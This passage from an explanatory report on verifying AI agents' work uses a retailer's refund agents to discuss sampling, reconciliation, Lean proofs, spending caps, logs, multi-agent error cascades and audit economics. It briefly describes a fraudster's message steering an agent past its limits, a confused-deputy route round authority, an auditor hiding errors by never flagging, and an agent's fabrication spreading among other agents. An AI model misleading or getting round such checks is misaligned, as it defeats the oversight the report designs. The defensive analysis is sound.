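These savings are idealised because they assume people can find the required numbers of correct and wrong answers to label without extra screening. On the other hand, Choi and colleagues used the correction formula, and the retailer's checker would fail their test even though it saves 42% with a well-chosen weight. The six-in-56 result is therefore better evidence against the formula than against AI verdicts in general.

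With some AI judges, no method would save many labels. Lyu and Thompson found that the AI scores, even after correction, explained at most 8.5% of the variation in workers' ratings. By the R² rule, using those scores would save at most 8.5% of the labels.

Translation is a more encouraging case. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, took six sets of translations that people had already scored, hid most of the scores, and estimated how much better one translation system was than another. Intervals based on one AI judge alone were very narrow, but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. When the judge's scores were combined with 20 to 200 human scores, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were consistently narrower than those based on the human scores alone. A more accurate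 automatic scorer narrowed them further.

The results also suggest a way to test a new version of an agent with fewer human scores. When people scored both systems on the same texts, the comparison was much more precise than when they scored each on different texts. Without AI scores, using different texts would have required 1.2 to 2.8 times as many human scores for the same precision. The retailer could run the old and new versions of its agent on the same refund requests, with payments disabled, and have staff read both decisions.

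An organisation may do even better by using the AI verdicts before the staff start reading. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple sample for human review, organised by the AI scores, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify their cost.

For the retailer, this means sampling flagged and unflagged decisions separately (stratified sampling). If staff read 700 of the 18,900 flagged decisions and 2,300 of the 981,100 unflagged ones, the margin of error falls to about 0.15 percentage points. Without the checker, they would have to read nearly 18,000 randomly chosen decisions to get the same margin. Dorner and colleagues' limit doesn't apply, because the decisions are no longer all equally likely to be chosen.

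The improvement is large because flagged decisions are under 2% of the total but contain 90% of the errors. Its size is approximate, since staff would expect to find just two or three errors among the 2,300 unflagged decisions they read, and one more or one fewer would change the estimate by more than 400 errors a month. Staff still need to read some unflagged decisions, because otherwise they would never find any of the 1,000 errors the checker missed.

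Staff have to label new decisions whenever the checker or the agents are updated. None of these methods corrects for errors that the staff miss. If the staff's estimate is too low, the AI verdicts will make it look more precise without correcting it.

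## Which actions can be fully checked or limited in advance?

Human reviewers and AI checkers miss errors because they have to judge each case. But some rules need no judgment, such as the rule that a refund must go to the card used to buy the jacket. A program can check all 1,000,000 decisions a month against such a rule and catch every violation, provided that the program and the records are correct. It is difficult, however, to write a rule that covers what the retailer cares about.

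### Reconciling the accounts

Reconciliation compares two separate records of the same events. Each night, the retailer's program tries to match every payment on the bank statement with an approved refund in its own records. If the retailer paid someone twice, or paid a refund that no agent approved, the mismatch shows up by morning.

Matching each payment to its approval finds more errors than comparing totals. If one customer gets $40 too much and another gets $40 too little, the totals agree even though both payments are wrong. But an exact match shows only that the retailer paid what its agents approved, so matching will not catch an approved refund for a jacket that was never torn.

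An ordinary program should do the matching when accounts are reconciled. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* describes FinBalance, a test in which AI models turn source documents into accounting entries and then into a balance sheet. The balance sheets from leading models differed significantly from those calculated from the models' own entries.

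### Type checks and tests

A type check confirms that each value is of the right kind, for example that the refund amount is a number. It rejects "full price" where the payment system needs a number, but it can't catch a $400 refund that should have been $40.

In a test, engineers run the system on a case whose right answer they already know. The retailer might keep 500 invented refund requests and rerun them after every change to the agents, which is a good way to notice that something has stopped working. Because the requests are a hand-picked sample, the results don't give an error rate, and an agent that passes today may answer the same request differently tomorrow.

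Organisations can also schedule checks of what an agent depends on. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, describe an agent that staff in an aerospace company's legal department had built to handle sensitive work. Nobody could say how they would know if it stopped working correctly. Levy and Berger propose regular checks that the agent can still reach its source documents, that its permissions are active, that its output contains the required fields and that it has a valid owner. They say that these checks detect operational failures but don't prove the agent's answers correct. They have tried their prototype only on six scenarios they wrote themselves.

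### Proofs that a computer checks

A formal proof covers every possible case, including those nobody thought to test. Someone writes the claim in a precise computer language, and a person or an AI model writes the proof. A small program called a kernel then checks that each step follows from the ones before, so it doesn't matter whether whoever wrote the proof is trustworthy. Many mathematicians use a system of this kind called Lean.

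In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, but *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about mathematics in Lean, points out that none of the three withdrawn ones did.

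The withdrawals alone are weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. All three result from one error, and 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so an error in a randomly chosen paper would more likely than not have been in one of those. The way Lean works is better evidence, since its kernel rejects a step if a wrong sign means it no longer follows.

Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. The forum user skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report. A second checker is only partial protection. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), an independent checker called nanoda didn't have this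 bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel bug and a different bug in nanoda. A proof written in good faith would probably not trigger such a bug.

### Proving the wrong statement

A more common problem is that the kernel checks the proof of whatever statement it receives, which may not be the one people had in mind. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean produces a false statement, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof of that version, but many other misstatements are true and can be proved, and Lean would accept those proofs.

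An expert would spot the zero at once. Other statements depend on far more code. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. A reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most important definitions, although he considers the working proof strong evidence that they are right.

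Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, so the presence of Lean code does not show that Lean checked the main result. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem posed in 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem.

AI models can help to compare a formal statement with its source. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, tested this on 471 Lean statements about mathematical functions, 289 of which were wrong, some of them deliberately. GPT-5.5 accepted 178 statements, including 28 wrong ones. Mei and Douglas then combined it with three other checks:

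- One AI model translates the Lean statement back into English, and another compares the translation with the original.
- A program puts numbers into both sides of an equation to see whether they agree.
- Another program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other, and contradictory assumptions can prove anything.

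With these additions, the system accepted only five wrong statements, and its catch rate rose from 90% to 98%. But it also flagged 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5 alone. The higher catch rate may justify the extra false alarms for a library of theorems that people will build on for years. The retailer would need this stricter check only for the few rules that govern its payment system.

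Suppose the retailer's engineers prove that no refund can exceed the purchase price. If "price" in the code means the list price, a customer who bought an $80 jacket for $40 in a sale can get $80 back. An agent could also refund the same jacket five times, because no single refund exceeds the price. The retailer should have asked for a proof that the total refunded on an order cannot exceed what the customer paid for it.

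### Limiting the damage

The retailer can limit the cost of a wrong decision even when nobody can write an exact rule for the right one. Suppose it lets agents approve refunds of up to $200 and sends anything larger to a person. A wrong refund by an agent can then cost at most $200. But if agents make a million of these decisions a month, the total loss could still reach $200 million a month.

The retailer therefore also sets a daily total. Its agents normally approve about $60 million of refunds a month, or $2 million a day, so it stops all payments once the day's refunds reach $2.2 million. If a fraudster persuaded the agents to pay out $10 million in 50,000 payments of $200, every payment would be within the first cap, but the daily total would limit that day's loss to $2.2 million, however small the payments were. The retailer therefore knows the most it can lose to bad refunds in a day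 without estimating an error rate.

The daily limit won't stop a smaller fraud, such as $1 million taken in 5,000 payments early in the morning, and honest customers will have to wait for their refunds once the limit is reached in the afternoon. Adding a limit of $500 a day per customer would force the fraudster to use 2,000 accounts to take the same $1 million that day. The daily limit also resets each morning, so if nobody investigates, losses could reach $66 million in a month.

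The program that enforces the limit on total refunds has to count refunds that agents have approved but not yet paid. Otherwise, if $1,000 remains and 100 agents each approve a $200 refund at the same moment, every refund passes the check and the retailer pays $20,000.

The cap per decision also creates work for the staff. If more than 0.3% of refunds exceed $200, the staff can't keep up, even if they stop random sampling. A higher cap shortens the queue but allows larger losses.

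Spending caps don't prevent other kinds of damage, such as an agent emailing the customer database to a stranger. The retailer can use narrow permissions to prevent these. An agent with no access to the full database can't send it to anyone, and one that can pay only the card used for the purchase can't send money to a fraudster's new bank account. The payment system should enforce these restrictions, because a clever message may cause a model to ignore its instructions.

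A delay before an irreversible step gives other checks time to finish. If the retailer holds refunds overnight, it can match orders, prices and approvals before the money leaves. If nobody checks anything in the meantime, the delay only postpones the loss.

The retailer can also release a new version of its agents in stages. If the new version starts with 1% of requests and 1% of the daily total, it can pay out at most $22,000 a day. If something goes wrong, engineers can return to the previous version (a rollback). This prevents further errors, and backups may restore deleted files, but neither recovers money already paid to customers.

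### Knight Capital

In August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a 45-minute fault in its ordinary trading software, which involved no AI agent. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains what happened.

Knight used an automated router to break customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In late July it installed new code on the router's eight servers in stages over several days, but a technician missed one server. That server still had old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the router's code that counted the shares already traded, and had not retested the old code afterwards.

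The new code reused a signal that had once switched on the old code. On August 1 customers began sending orders that carried this signal, and the eighth server kept trading because it didn't register that it had already filled them. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades. The staged release didn't reveal the fault because the orders that triggered it started only after the last stage.

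Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. Staff had to notice the problem on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old code, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

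Reconciling the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have exposed the problem quickly. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight, it gave this check as an example of the controls the firm lacked.

US law already required such controls. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule almost two years before the loss, pointed to the growth of automated trading. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires brokers to have controls designed to reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. Brokers must also screen for orders that are too large, individually or over a short period, and for apparent duplicates. These checks resemble the retailer's combination of a $200 cap and a daily total, which also guards against a faulty program doing great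 damage through many small orders.

The rule also requires the chief executive to certify the controls every year. Knight's certification for 2012 was defective. The SEC found that, in its reviews, the firm had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and had done too little to examine how the router might malfunction.

### Records of what the agents did

Knight's staff couldn't quickly tell where the unwanted trades were coming from, because the account held positions from several sources. A good log records which system took each action, when, and on what information. Organisations can also make a log tamper-evident, so that any later change leaves a trace.

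One way to detect later changes to a log is to use hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data almost certainly changes the hash. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes a refund from $80 to $40, the hash of that entry no longer matches the one recorded in the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the retailer should send the latest hash to an outsider each day.

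A digital signature ties a record to whoever made it. The system signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check which key signed it and whether it has changed since. For example, the US Government Publishing Office attests in its PDF of the market access rule that the document has not changed since the office issued it. This is evidence that the text is authentic, but it doesn't show whether the rule works or whether Knight followed it.

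The retailer's signed log can similarly prove that a particular version of its agents approved an $80 refund at 10:42, but not that the jacket was torn. Anyone who steals the signing key can also add false entries, and an action that bypasses the log leaves no entry to check. Reconciling the log with bank records would reveal a payment missing from the log, but not a missing refusal, because the bank has no record of refusals.

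Complete records make the other methods work better. Staff can't draw a valid random sample of decisions if some are missing from the log. If one version of the agents turns out to be faulty, the log lets the retailer find every refund that version approved. The log may also serve as evidence in a dispute.

### Safeguards in 157 agent projects

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, looked for safeguards and tests in 157 popular open-source agent projects. The table lists the safeguard that most directly addresses each risk. A sandbox is an environment that isolates an agent's actions from the rest of the computer.

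| What the agent can do | Direct safeguard | Projects with the safeguard | Projects without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send data or trigger actions over a network | Permission rules | 102 | 54 |
| Reach passwords and other credentials | Protecting or hiding them | 99 | 56 |
| Read or change files | Sandbox | 107 | 46 |
| Run commands on the computer | Sandbox | 103 | 45 |
| Use plugins that add new abilities | Explicit registration of plugins | 105 | 39 |
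| Use a web browser | Limits on sites and browser data | 87 | 32 |

Each safeguard is missing from between a quarter and just over a third of the projects that need it. Approval and authorisation controls are more common, appearing in 137 of the 148 projects whose agents can run commands. These controls include automatic access checks as well as prompts that ask a person. In Anthropic's test, 86% of people approved a dangerous command when prompted, which suggests that a sandbox would protect better than prompts do.

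Of the 157 projects, 137 also have conventional software tests, and 95 have tests aimed at security or safety. Only eight test whether an attacker can manipulate the agent, for instance with instructions hidden in a web page. Among the projects where Dai and colleagues saw a way for untrusted text to influence the agent's actions, 97.8% have no such test.

The counts record which projects have a safeguard, but not how well it works. Some projects may have protections that don't appear in their public code, such as controls run by a hosting company. The sample leans towards coding and browser agents, so a retailer's own system could be quite different.

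In 152 of the projects, an agent had several ways to do much the same thing, and a safeguard on one might not cover the others. For example, an agent that can't delete a file with its file tool may still delete it by running a command. Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each safeguard to the thing it protects and writing tests that fail if somebody removes the safeguard. The retailer would put its caps on the payment account, which every refund has to pass through, and then test them by trying to pay $201 by every route its agents have.

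## What happens when agents depend on each other?

So far each refund decision has counted as one action by one agent. In practice an agent may take twenty steps to reach a decision, or several agents may share the work, and a mistake at any point can spoil the result. If each step is right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance that all twenty steps are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. For a hundred steps, it is about 37%.

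For a twenty-step decision to be right 99% of the time, each step can go wrong only about once in 2,000 attempts. An agent that looks nearly perfect on single steps can therefore be poor at long tasks.

### Checks and retries

Suppose a program checks every step, catches 90% of errors and makes the agent redo any step it flags. Or suppose it checks only the finished result, with the same catch rate, and makes the agent start again if it finds an error. The table shows how many of the results that pass are right, assuming no false alarms.

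| Arrangement | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 82% | 37% |
| One check at the end | 98% | 85% |
| A check after every step | 98% | 90% |

Over twenty steps the two kinds of check do equally well, but the check at the end adds about 20% to the agent's work, while redoing single steps adds less than 1%. Over a hundred steps, an agent checked only at the end has to run the whole chain 2.3 times on average to produce one result that passes. A check at the end also comes too late for any step that has already changed something. If the fifth step paid the customer, running the chain again may pay them twice.

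These figures assume that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. But an agent that misread a blurred receipt will probably misread it again, and an AI checker may well make the same mistake.

Errors that cluster in certain cases cause fewer chains to fail than the same number of independent errors. Suppose the agent handles each refund request in a chain of twenty steps. If it gets each step wrong 1% of the time, independently, 82% of chains succeed. If it instead never errs on nine-tenths of requests and gets each step wrong 10% of the time on the rest, the average is still 1% per step, but 91% of chains succeed, because many of the errors fall in chains that had already failed.

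### A test on purchasing records

*The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) tested this kind of arithmetic on a multinational company's records of 251,734 purchases. A purchase has about six recorded events on average, such as receiving the goods or paying the invoice.

Pal and Bhattacharya's agent is a simulation without a language model. It learns from the earliest 80% of cases which step most often came next in each situation, based on the last event, the type of item, the amount of money and whether a person or a computer was acting. It then works through the remaining 50,347 cases, choosing the most common next step each time. It asks a person for help if the situation is rare, a lot of money is involved or the next step is too uncertain. Pal and Bhattacharya measure uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely next steps make 1 bit, and four make 2.

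With the limit at 2 bits, the agent handled 42.3% of cases without a request for help, but it completed only about 38% of those without a wrong step (16.1% of all cases).

| Uncertainty limit | Requests for help per case | Cases with no request and no wrong step | Cases with no wrong step, if people are always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 3.3% | 55.6% |
| 2 bits | 2.26 | 16.1% | 49.6% |
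| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 23.1% | 45.2% |

A looser limit saves human work but lets more wrong steps through.

Pal and Bhattacharya also tried to predict the last column by assuming that each step is right or wrong independently of the others. For each step the agent takes alone, they estimate the probability that it is right as the share of earlier cases that took the most common next step. They count steps handled by people as certain to be right, multiply the probabilities along each case and average over all cases. At 2 bits, this predicts 40.4%, but the actual figure is 49.6%. The prediction is too low even though it slightly overestimates the agent's accuracy on single steps (67.5%, against an actual 63.7%). They attribute the gap to correct steps clustering together, because a case on the standard route tends to stay on it.

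A "wrong" step in this test is one that differs from what the company recorded next. Some of those steps may have been acceptable, and some of the recorded ones may have been mistakes, so 16.1% does not predict how a modern AI agent would do. The difference between steps and whole cases is more likely to apply to modern agents too. In the full records, a limit of 1.5 bits would let the agent take 53.3% of steps alone, but only 7.1% of cases would run from start to finish without a person. So if a supplier claims that its agents handle half of all steps unaided, people may still have to intervene in almost every case.

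### Do later agents correct earlier ones?

When several agents work in sequence, a later one may notice an earlier one's mistake or add its own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the same model answered factual questions about the article. Its score fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and it was asked to change the style rather than check the facts.

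Newer models sometimes improve on what they receive. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested chains of up to three models that answered the same question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The later models seem to have removed some true statements along with the doubtful ones. But the averages for each model show that GPT-5.3 always answered first and Llama-3-70B always third, so some of the improvement may come from Llama making fewer unsupported claims in general rather than from correcting earlier answers.

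The damage an error does seems to depend heavily on where it enters. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted false information in six kinds of agent team that were answering questions from several documents. When they planted it in a single agent's input, the teams' average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. When it reached every agent that read the shared input, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points. For the retailer, a mistake in the refund policy that all its agents read is probably much more dangerous than one agent misreading one case.

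An error can also become more convincing as more agents repeat it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this with a formula in which each mention gives an agent another chance to adopt the error. If an agent has a 20% chance of believing one mention, it has a 49% chance of believing the error after three different agents mention it (1 − 0.8³), even if all three copied from the same source. Better models may not solve this. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached near-total agreement and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that this happens because large models give other agents more persuasive reasons.

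A coordinator that checks the agents' work can limit the spread of errors, though this doesn't guarantee better results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving both the same computing budget. It estimates that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. But error growth did not significantly predict success once the analysis accounted for other differences, such as the extra computing teams use to coordinate.

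The task mattered more. Teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents can research different parts of the question at once. Teams of separate agents did 70% worse than a single agent in a planning game, where each step depends on the one before. On average, teams did about as well as single agents. The retailer might gain by having one agent look up the order while another studies the photograph, but splitting steps that must be done in order among several agents would probably worsen the results.

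### Faults that no single agent shows

Hammond and colleagues warn that an AI system can work as intended when tested alone and still contribute to serious harm in a network. Suppose one of the retailer's agents describes photographs and another applies the refund policy. The first mistakes a crease in a jacket for a tear and writes "torn on arrival", and the second correctly follows the policy for torn items and approves a refund. Testing each agent alone would show no fault in the second and only a small error in the first, which does no harm until another agent acts on it.

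*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a study by Barrak of agents that plan, carry out and criticise work. A flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. The report recommends that agents pass on information in fixed fields rather than free text, and that a final check compare the result with the user's original request. At the retailer, the final check would have to use the photograph itself, because the written description already contains the mistake.

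It is also hard to tell afterwards which agent caused a failure. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent in a team and then tried to identify it. They found the right one 43% of the time by measuring how much each agent's own behaviour had changed, and 77% of the time when they also allowed for changes each agent had inherited from earlier ones.

When agents hand on a task, the permission that reaches the tool carrying it out can be broader, longer-lasting or harder to trace than the one first granted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this authority drift. Suppose the retailer's refund agent may approve up to $200, while its payments agent can pay any amount because it also pays suppliers. A fraudster persuades the refund agent to send the message "refund approved, pay $5,000". The payments agent is allowed to pay that much and treats the request as authorised.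 Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks the authority to do something gets the program to use its own.

The remedy is to attach the original limits to the task. The refund agent would pass on a signed permission to pay up to $200, on one order, to one card, before midnight. The payment system would check that permission before paying.

Feedback loops are harder to control. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. Other agents accepted one agent's fabrication as fact, and it became a shared convention that resisted correction. Something similar could happen if the retailer's agents consult notes on past decisions. If one agent wrongly recorded that worn jackets qualify for a refund in December, others might follow the note, and their decisions would then look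 like further precedents.

Whether such an error dies out depends on how many new errors each one causes. If each wrong note leads to 0.5 more on average, one mistake results in about two wrong notes, counting the first. At 0.9 the total is about ten, and above 1 it can keep growing until somebody intervenes. Marking which notes a person has verified, and regularly comparing the rest with the written policy, should reduce the number of new errors each wrong note causes.

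Customers' agents, which the retailer doesn't control, can also create loops. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' own agents have begun to use companies' customer services. Suppose a customer's agent rewords a bad claim each time the retailer refuses it. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of wrongly succeeding, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is about 18%. The retailer can prevent this by linking repeated claims to the same order and limiting how many it will consider.

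Most of this evidence comes from experiments, because few organisations seem to run such systems yet. Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026 and concluded that companies rarely connect agents deliberately. Coding agents that hand parts of a task to other agents are an exception. Separate agents may also affect each other through shared documents and calendars.

### When many firms fail together

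Agents that never communicate can still fail together if they run on the same model. Suppose 100 firms each face a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million because of a fault in their AI agents. The expected total loss is $10 million a year regardless of how the failures are related, but the chance of a very large total loss depends on that relationship.

| How much of each firm's risk comes from a fault they all share | Expected total loss per year | Chance of losing $100 million or more in a year |
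|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | About 1 in 13 million |
| One-tenth | $10 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Half | $10 million | About 1 in 200 |
| All | $10 million | 1 in 100 |

If the 100 firms' failures are independent, ten or more will almost never fail in the same year. If every failure comes from a shared fault, there is a 1% chance that all of them fail together and lose $1 billion. Even if only a small part of the risk is shared, a disaster is far more likely than if the failures were independent.

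Each firm's own risk is 1% in every row, so a firm can't tell from its own records which row it is in. It also has little reason to care unless its suppliers, customers or insurer would fail in the same year. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the theory behind this, which Kleinberg and Raghavan set out in 2021. Each organisation may be right to choose the shared system because that system makes the best individual decisions, but the correlated failures can leave society worse off than if everyone had used less accurate, independent judgment.

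Individuals can suffer when firms rely on the same system, even if no firm loses money. If ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and do so independently, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 1 in 10 billion. If all ten use a system that makes identical decisions, the chance is 1 in 10.

There is much less evidence on how many firms rely on the same models. Hammond and colleagues argue that there are few leading models because they cost so much to train, and they forecast that many agents will run on a few similar ones. They also note that some newer developers had built leading models more cheaply. Nobody seems to have published a count of firms by the model their agents depend on. Such a count would be difficult because many firms get their agents through office software or a specialist supplier, and two products with different names may run on the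 same model.

### What a second supplier buys

Agents running on the same model make very similar mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between their errors. At that level, ten such agents contribute about as much as 1.4 independent forecasters.

As with AI checkers, changing the supplier may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74 to 0.82, although three companies built them. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which would distort the comparison. Some correlation is also unavoidable with the paper's measure of error, the forecast probability minus the outcome, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes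 every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. These correlations are therefore good evidence that models from different suppliers are not independent, but they don't give the probability that two suppliers' refund agents will fail in the same week.

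Suppose the 100 firms divide equally between two suppliers, each with a 1% chance per year of a fault that hits all its customers. If the faults are independent, the chance of losing $1 billion falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. But the chance of losing at least $500 million rises from 1% to about 2%, because either supplier can now cause such a loss. The expected loss stays at $10 million. If the suppliers' faults have a correlation of 0.5, the two fail together about once in 200 years, so adding the second supplier only halves the chance of losing $1 billion.

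Using models from different suppliers probably helps more with some faults than with others. An outage or a bad update will usually affect only one supplier's models. But a forged receipt that gets past one model may well get past the other too, especially if their training data was similar.

The retailer could split its refund decisions evenly between two suppliers. A bad update from one would then affect about 17,000 decisions a day instead of 33,000, and the retailer could move all the work to the other supplier once it noticed. Keeping the second supplier only as a backup would protect the retailer against outages, but every decision would go through the faulty model until someone spotted the problem.

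Using two suppliers also splits the sample that staff check, as frequent model updates do. If staff find no errors in a month, the upper bound on each supplier's error rate is 0.2%, instead of 0.1% with one supplier. Both suppliers' agents would also pay refunds through the same account, so a fault in the payment software could affect any refund approved by either model.

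## How much checking is worth paying for?

A check pays for itself when it saves more than it costs. Suppose an action has a probability p of being wrong, a wrong action costs L, and a reviewer notices a share s of the errors they read. A check then saves p × L × s on average, so if it costs c, it is worth buying when

p × L × s > c

Suppose the retailer's staff notice 80% of errors and stop those refunds before they are paid. Reading an average decision saves 0.01 × $50 × 0.8, or $0.40, and costs $5. Reading a decision that the automated checker has flagged, which has a 48% chance of being wrong, saves about $19. Reading a decision breaks even when it has a 12.5% chance of being wrong.

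The catch rate matters as much as the error rate. If the staff were as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, reading a flagged decision would save only about $3.20, and the retailer would lose money on every flag it read. Timing matters too, because staff who read a refund after the customer has spent it probably save nothing on that refund, although they may help engineers fix the agents.

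### Tiers of checking

The $0.40 includes only ordinary errors. Suppose ten of the million decisions are again severe failures that cost $1 million each. Each decision then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a severe failure, which adds $8 to the average saving from reading it. Reading all million decisions would cost $5 million and save $8.4 million, so the retailer should read them all if it can find enough staff.

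The organisation can get most of that saving far more cheaply if it knows that severe failures occur only among 20,000 high-stakes decisions. Reading those decisions costs $100,000 and saves $8 million.

| Kind of decision | Number a month | Average saving from reading one, at a cost of $5 |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 20,000 | $400 |
| Flagged by the automated checker | 18,900 | $19 |
| Average decision, ordinary errors only | 1,000,000 | $0.40 |
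| Passed by the automated checker, ordinary errors only | 981,100 | $0.04 |

The cheapest checks should therefore cover every decision. Exact rules, such as a ban on refunds above the purchase price, come first because they cost almost nothing and need no human reader. The AI checker comes next. It saves money only if someone acts on its flags. If staff read every flag, the checker and the staff together save $0.36 per decision and cost about $0.10.

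Reading every high-stakes decision and every flagged one would take about 39,000 reads a month, 13 times what the staff can manage. This would still be well worth the cost of $195,000 a month, so the retailer should hire more reviewers. Until it does, the staff should read the high-stakes decisions first, then the largest flagged refunds.

### Why a random sample has to stay

The retailer needs to read some of the decisions that the checker has passed, because it has no other way to estimate how much reading them saves. The estimate here is four cents per decision, against a cost of $5, so by the same rule reading them would otherwise be a waste.

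Suppose fraudsters find a story that gets past both the agents and the checker, and the number of unflagged wrong decisions rises from 1,000 to 20,000 a month. The retailer loses another $950,000 a month, but the checker flags about as many decisions as before, and the staff still find that about half of those are wrong. If the staff reviewed a random sample of 1,000 unflagged decisions, at a cost of $5,000, they would find about 16 errors instead of the usual one or so.

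Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, propose the same arrangement for training AI models. A judge, who may be a person, reviews every answer that an AI auditor flags, plus a random share of the rest. Software draws the random share after the auditor has decided and keeps the draw hidden, so an auditor that never flags anything can't hide errors. Errors from the random share get more weight in the overall error rate, as in a stratified sample. Agarwal and colleagues add that nobody should record an unreviewed answer as correct.

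Adding more AI checkers can't replace the random sample unless the retailer makes assumptions about how the checkers' errors are related. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), a random audit needs no such assumptions, although it does need correct human verdicts.

The best decisions to read for measuring errors are not always the best ones to read for stopping them. Gao and colleagues' method for measuring errors favours cases whose verdicts are hard to predict. If a flagged $500 refund is 95% likely to be wrong, reading it saves a lot of money but adds little information. The retailer therefore needs a separate budget for measurement, even if it is small.

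*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives a rule for dividing such a budget between cheap automatic scores and expensive trusted labels. The share of money spent on trusted labels should equal the share of the remaining uncertainty that comes from having too few of them. If half of the uncertainty comes from having too few human reads, but only a tenth of the money goes to them, the retailer should buy more. In the paper's experiment, only 5% of cases had trusted labels. The method ranked AI systems with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling every case, although under the rule more labels should have been bought.

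### Making carelessness expensive

The example so far assumes that checking does not change the error rate. But if a contractor runs the refund agents, it may take more care when it expects checks. Suppose the contractor can save $2 per decision by cutting corners, for example by not examining the photographs carefully. The staff read 0.3% of decisions and notice 80% of the cut corners in those they read, so the contractor has a 0.24% chance of being caught each time. The penalty has to exceed $2/0.0024, or about $833, to make cutting corners unprofitable.

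The $833 penalty is much larger than the $50 error because most cut corners go unpunished. A contractor that cut corners on all one million decisions would gain $2 million. The staff would catch it 2,400 times, so its penalties would also total $2 million.

If the retailer only corrects the errors it finds, the contractor faces no penalty for being caught. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) makes a similar point about models that define an audit as "inspect and correct". Such models leave out the choice of penalty, although detection and punishment are separate decisions.

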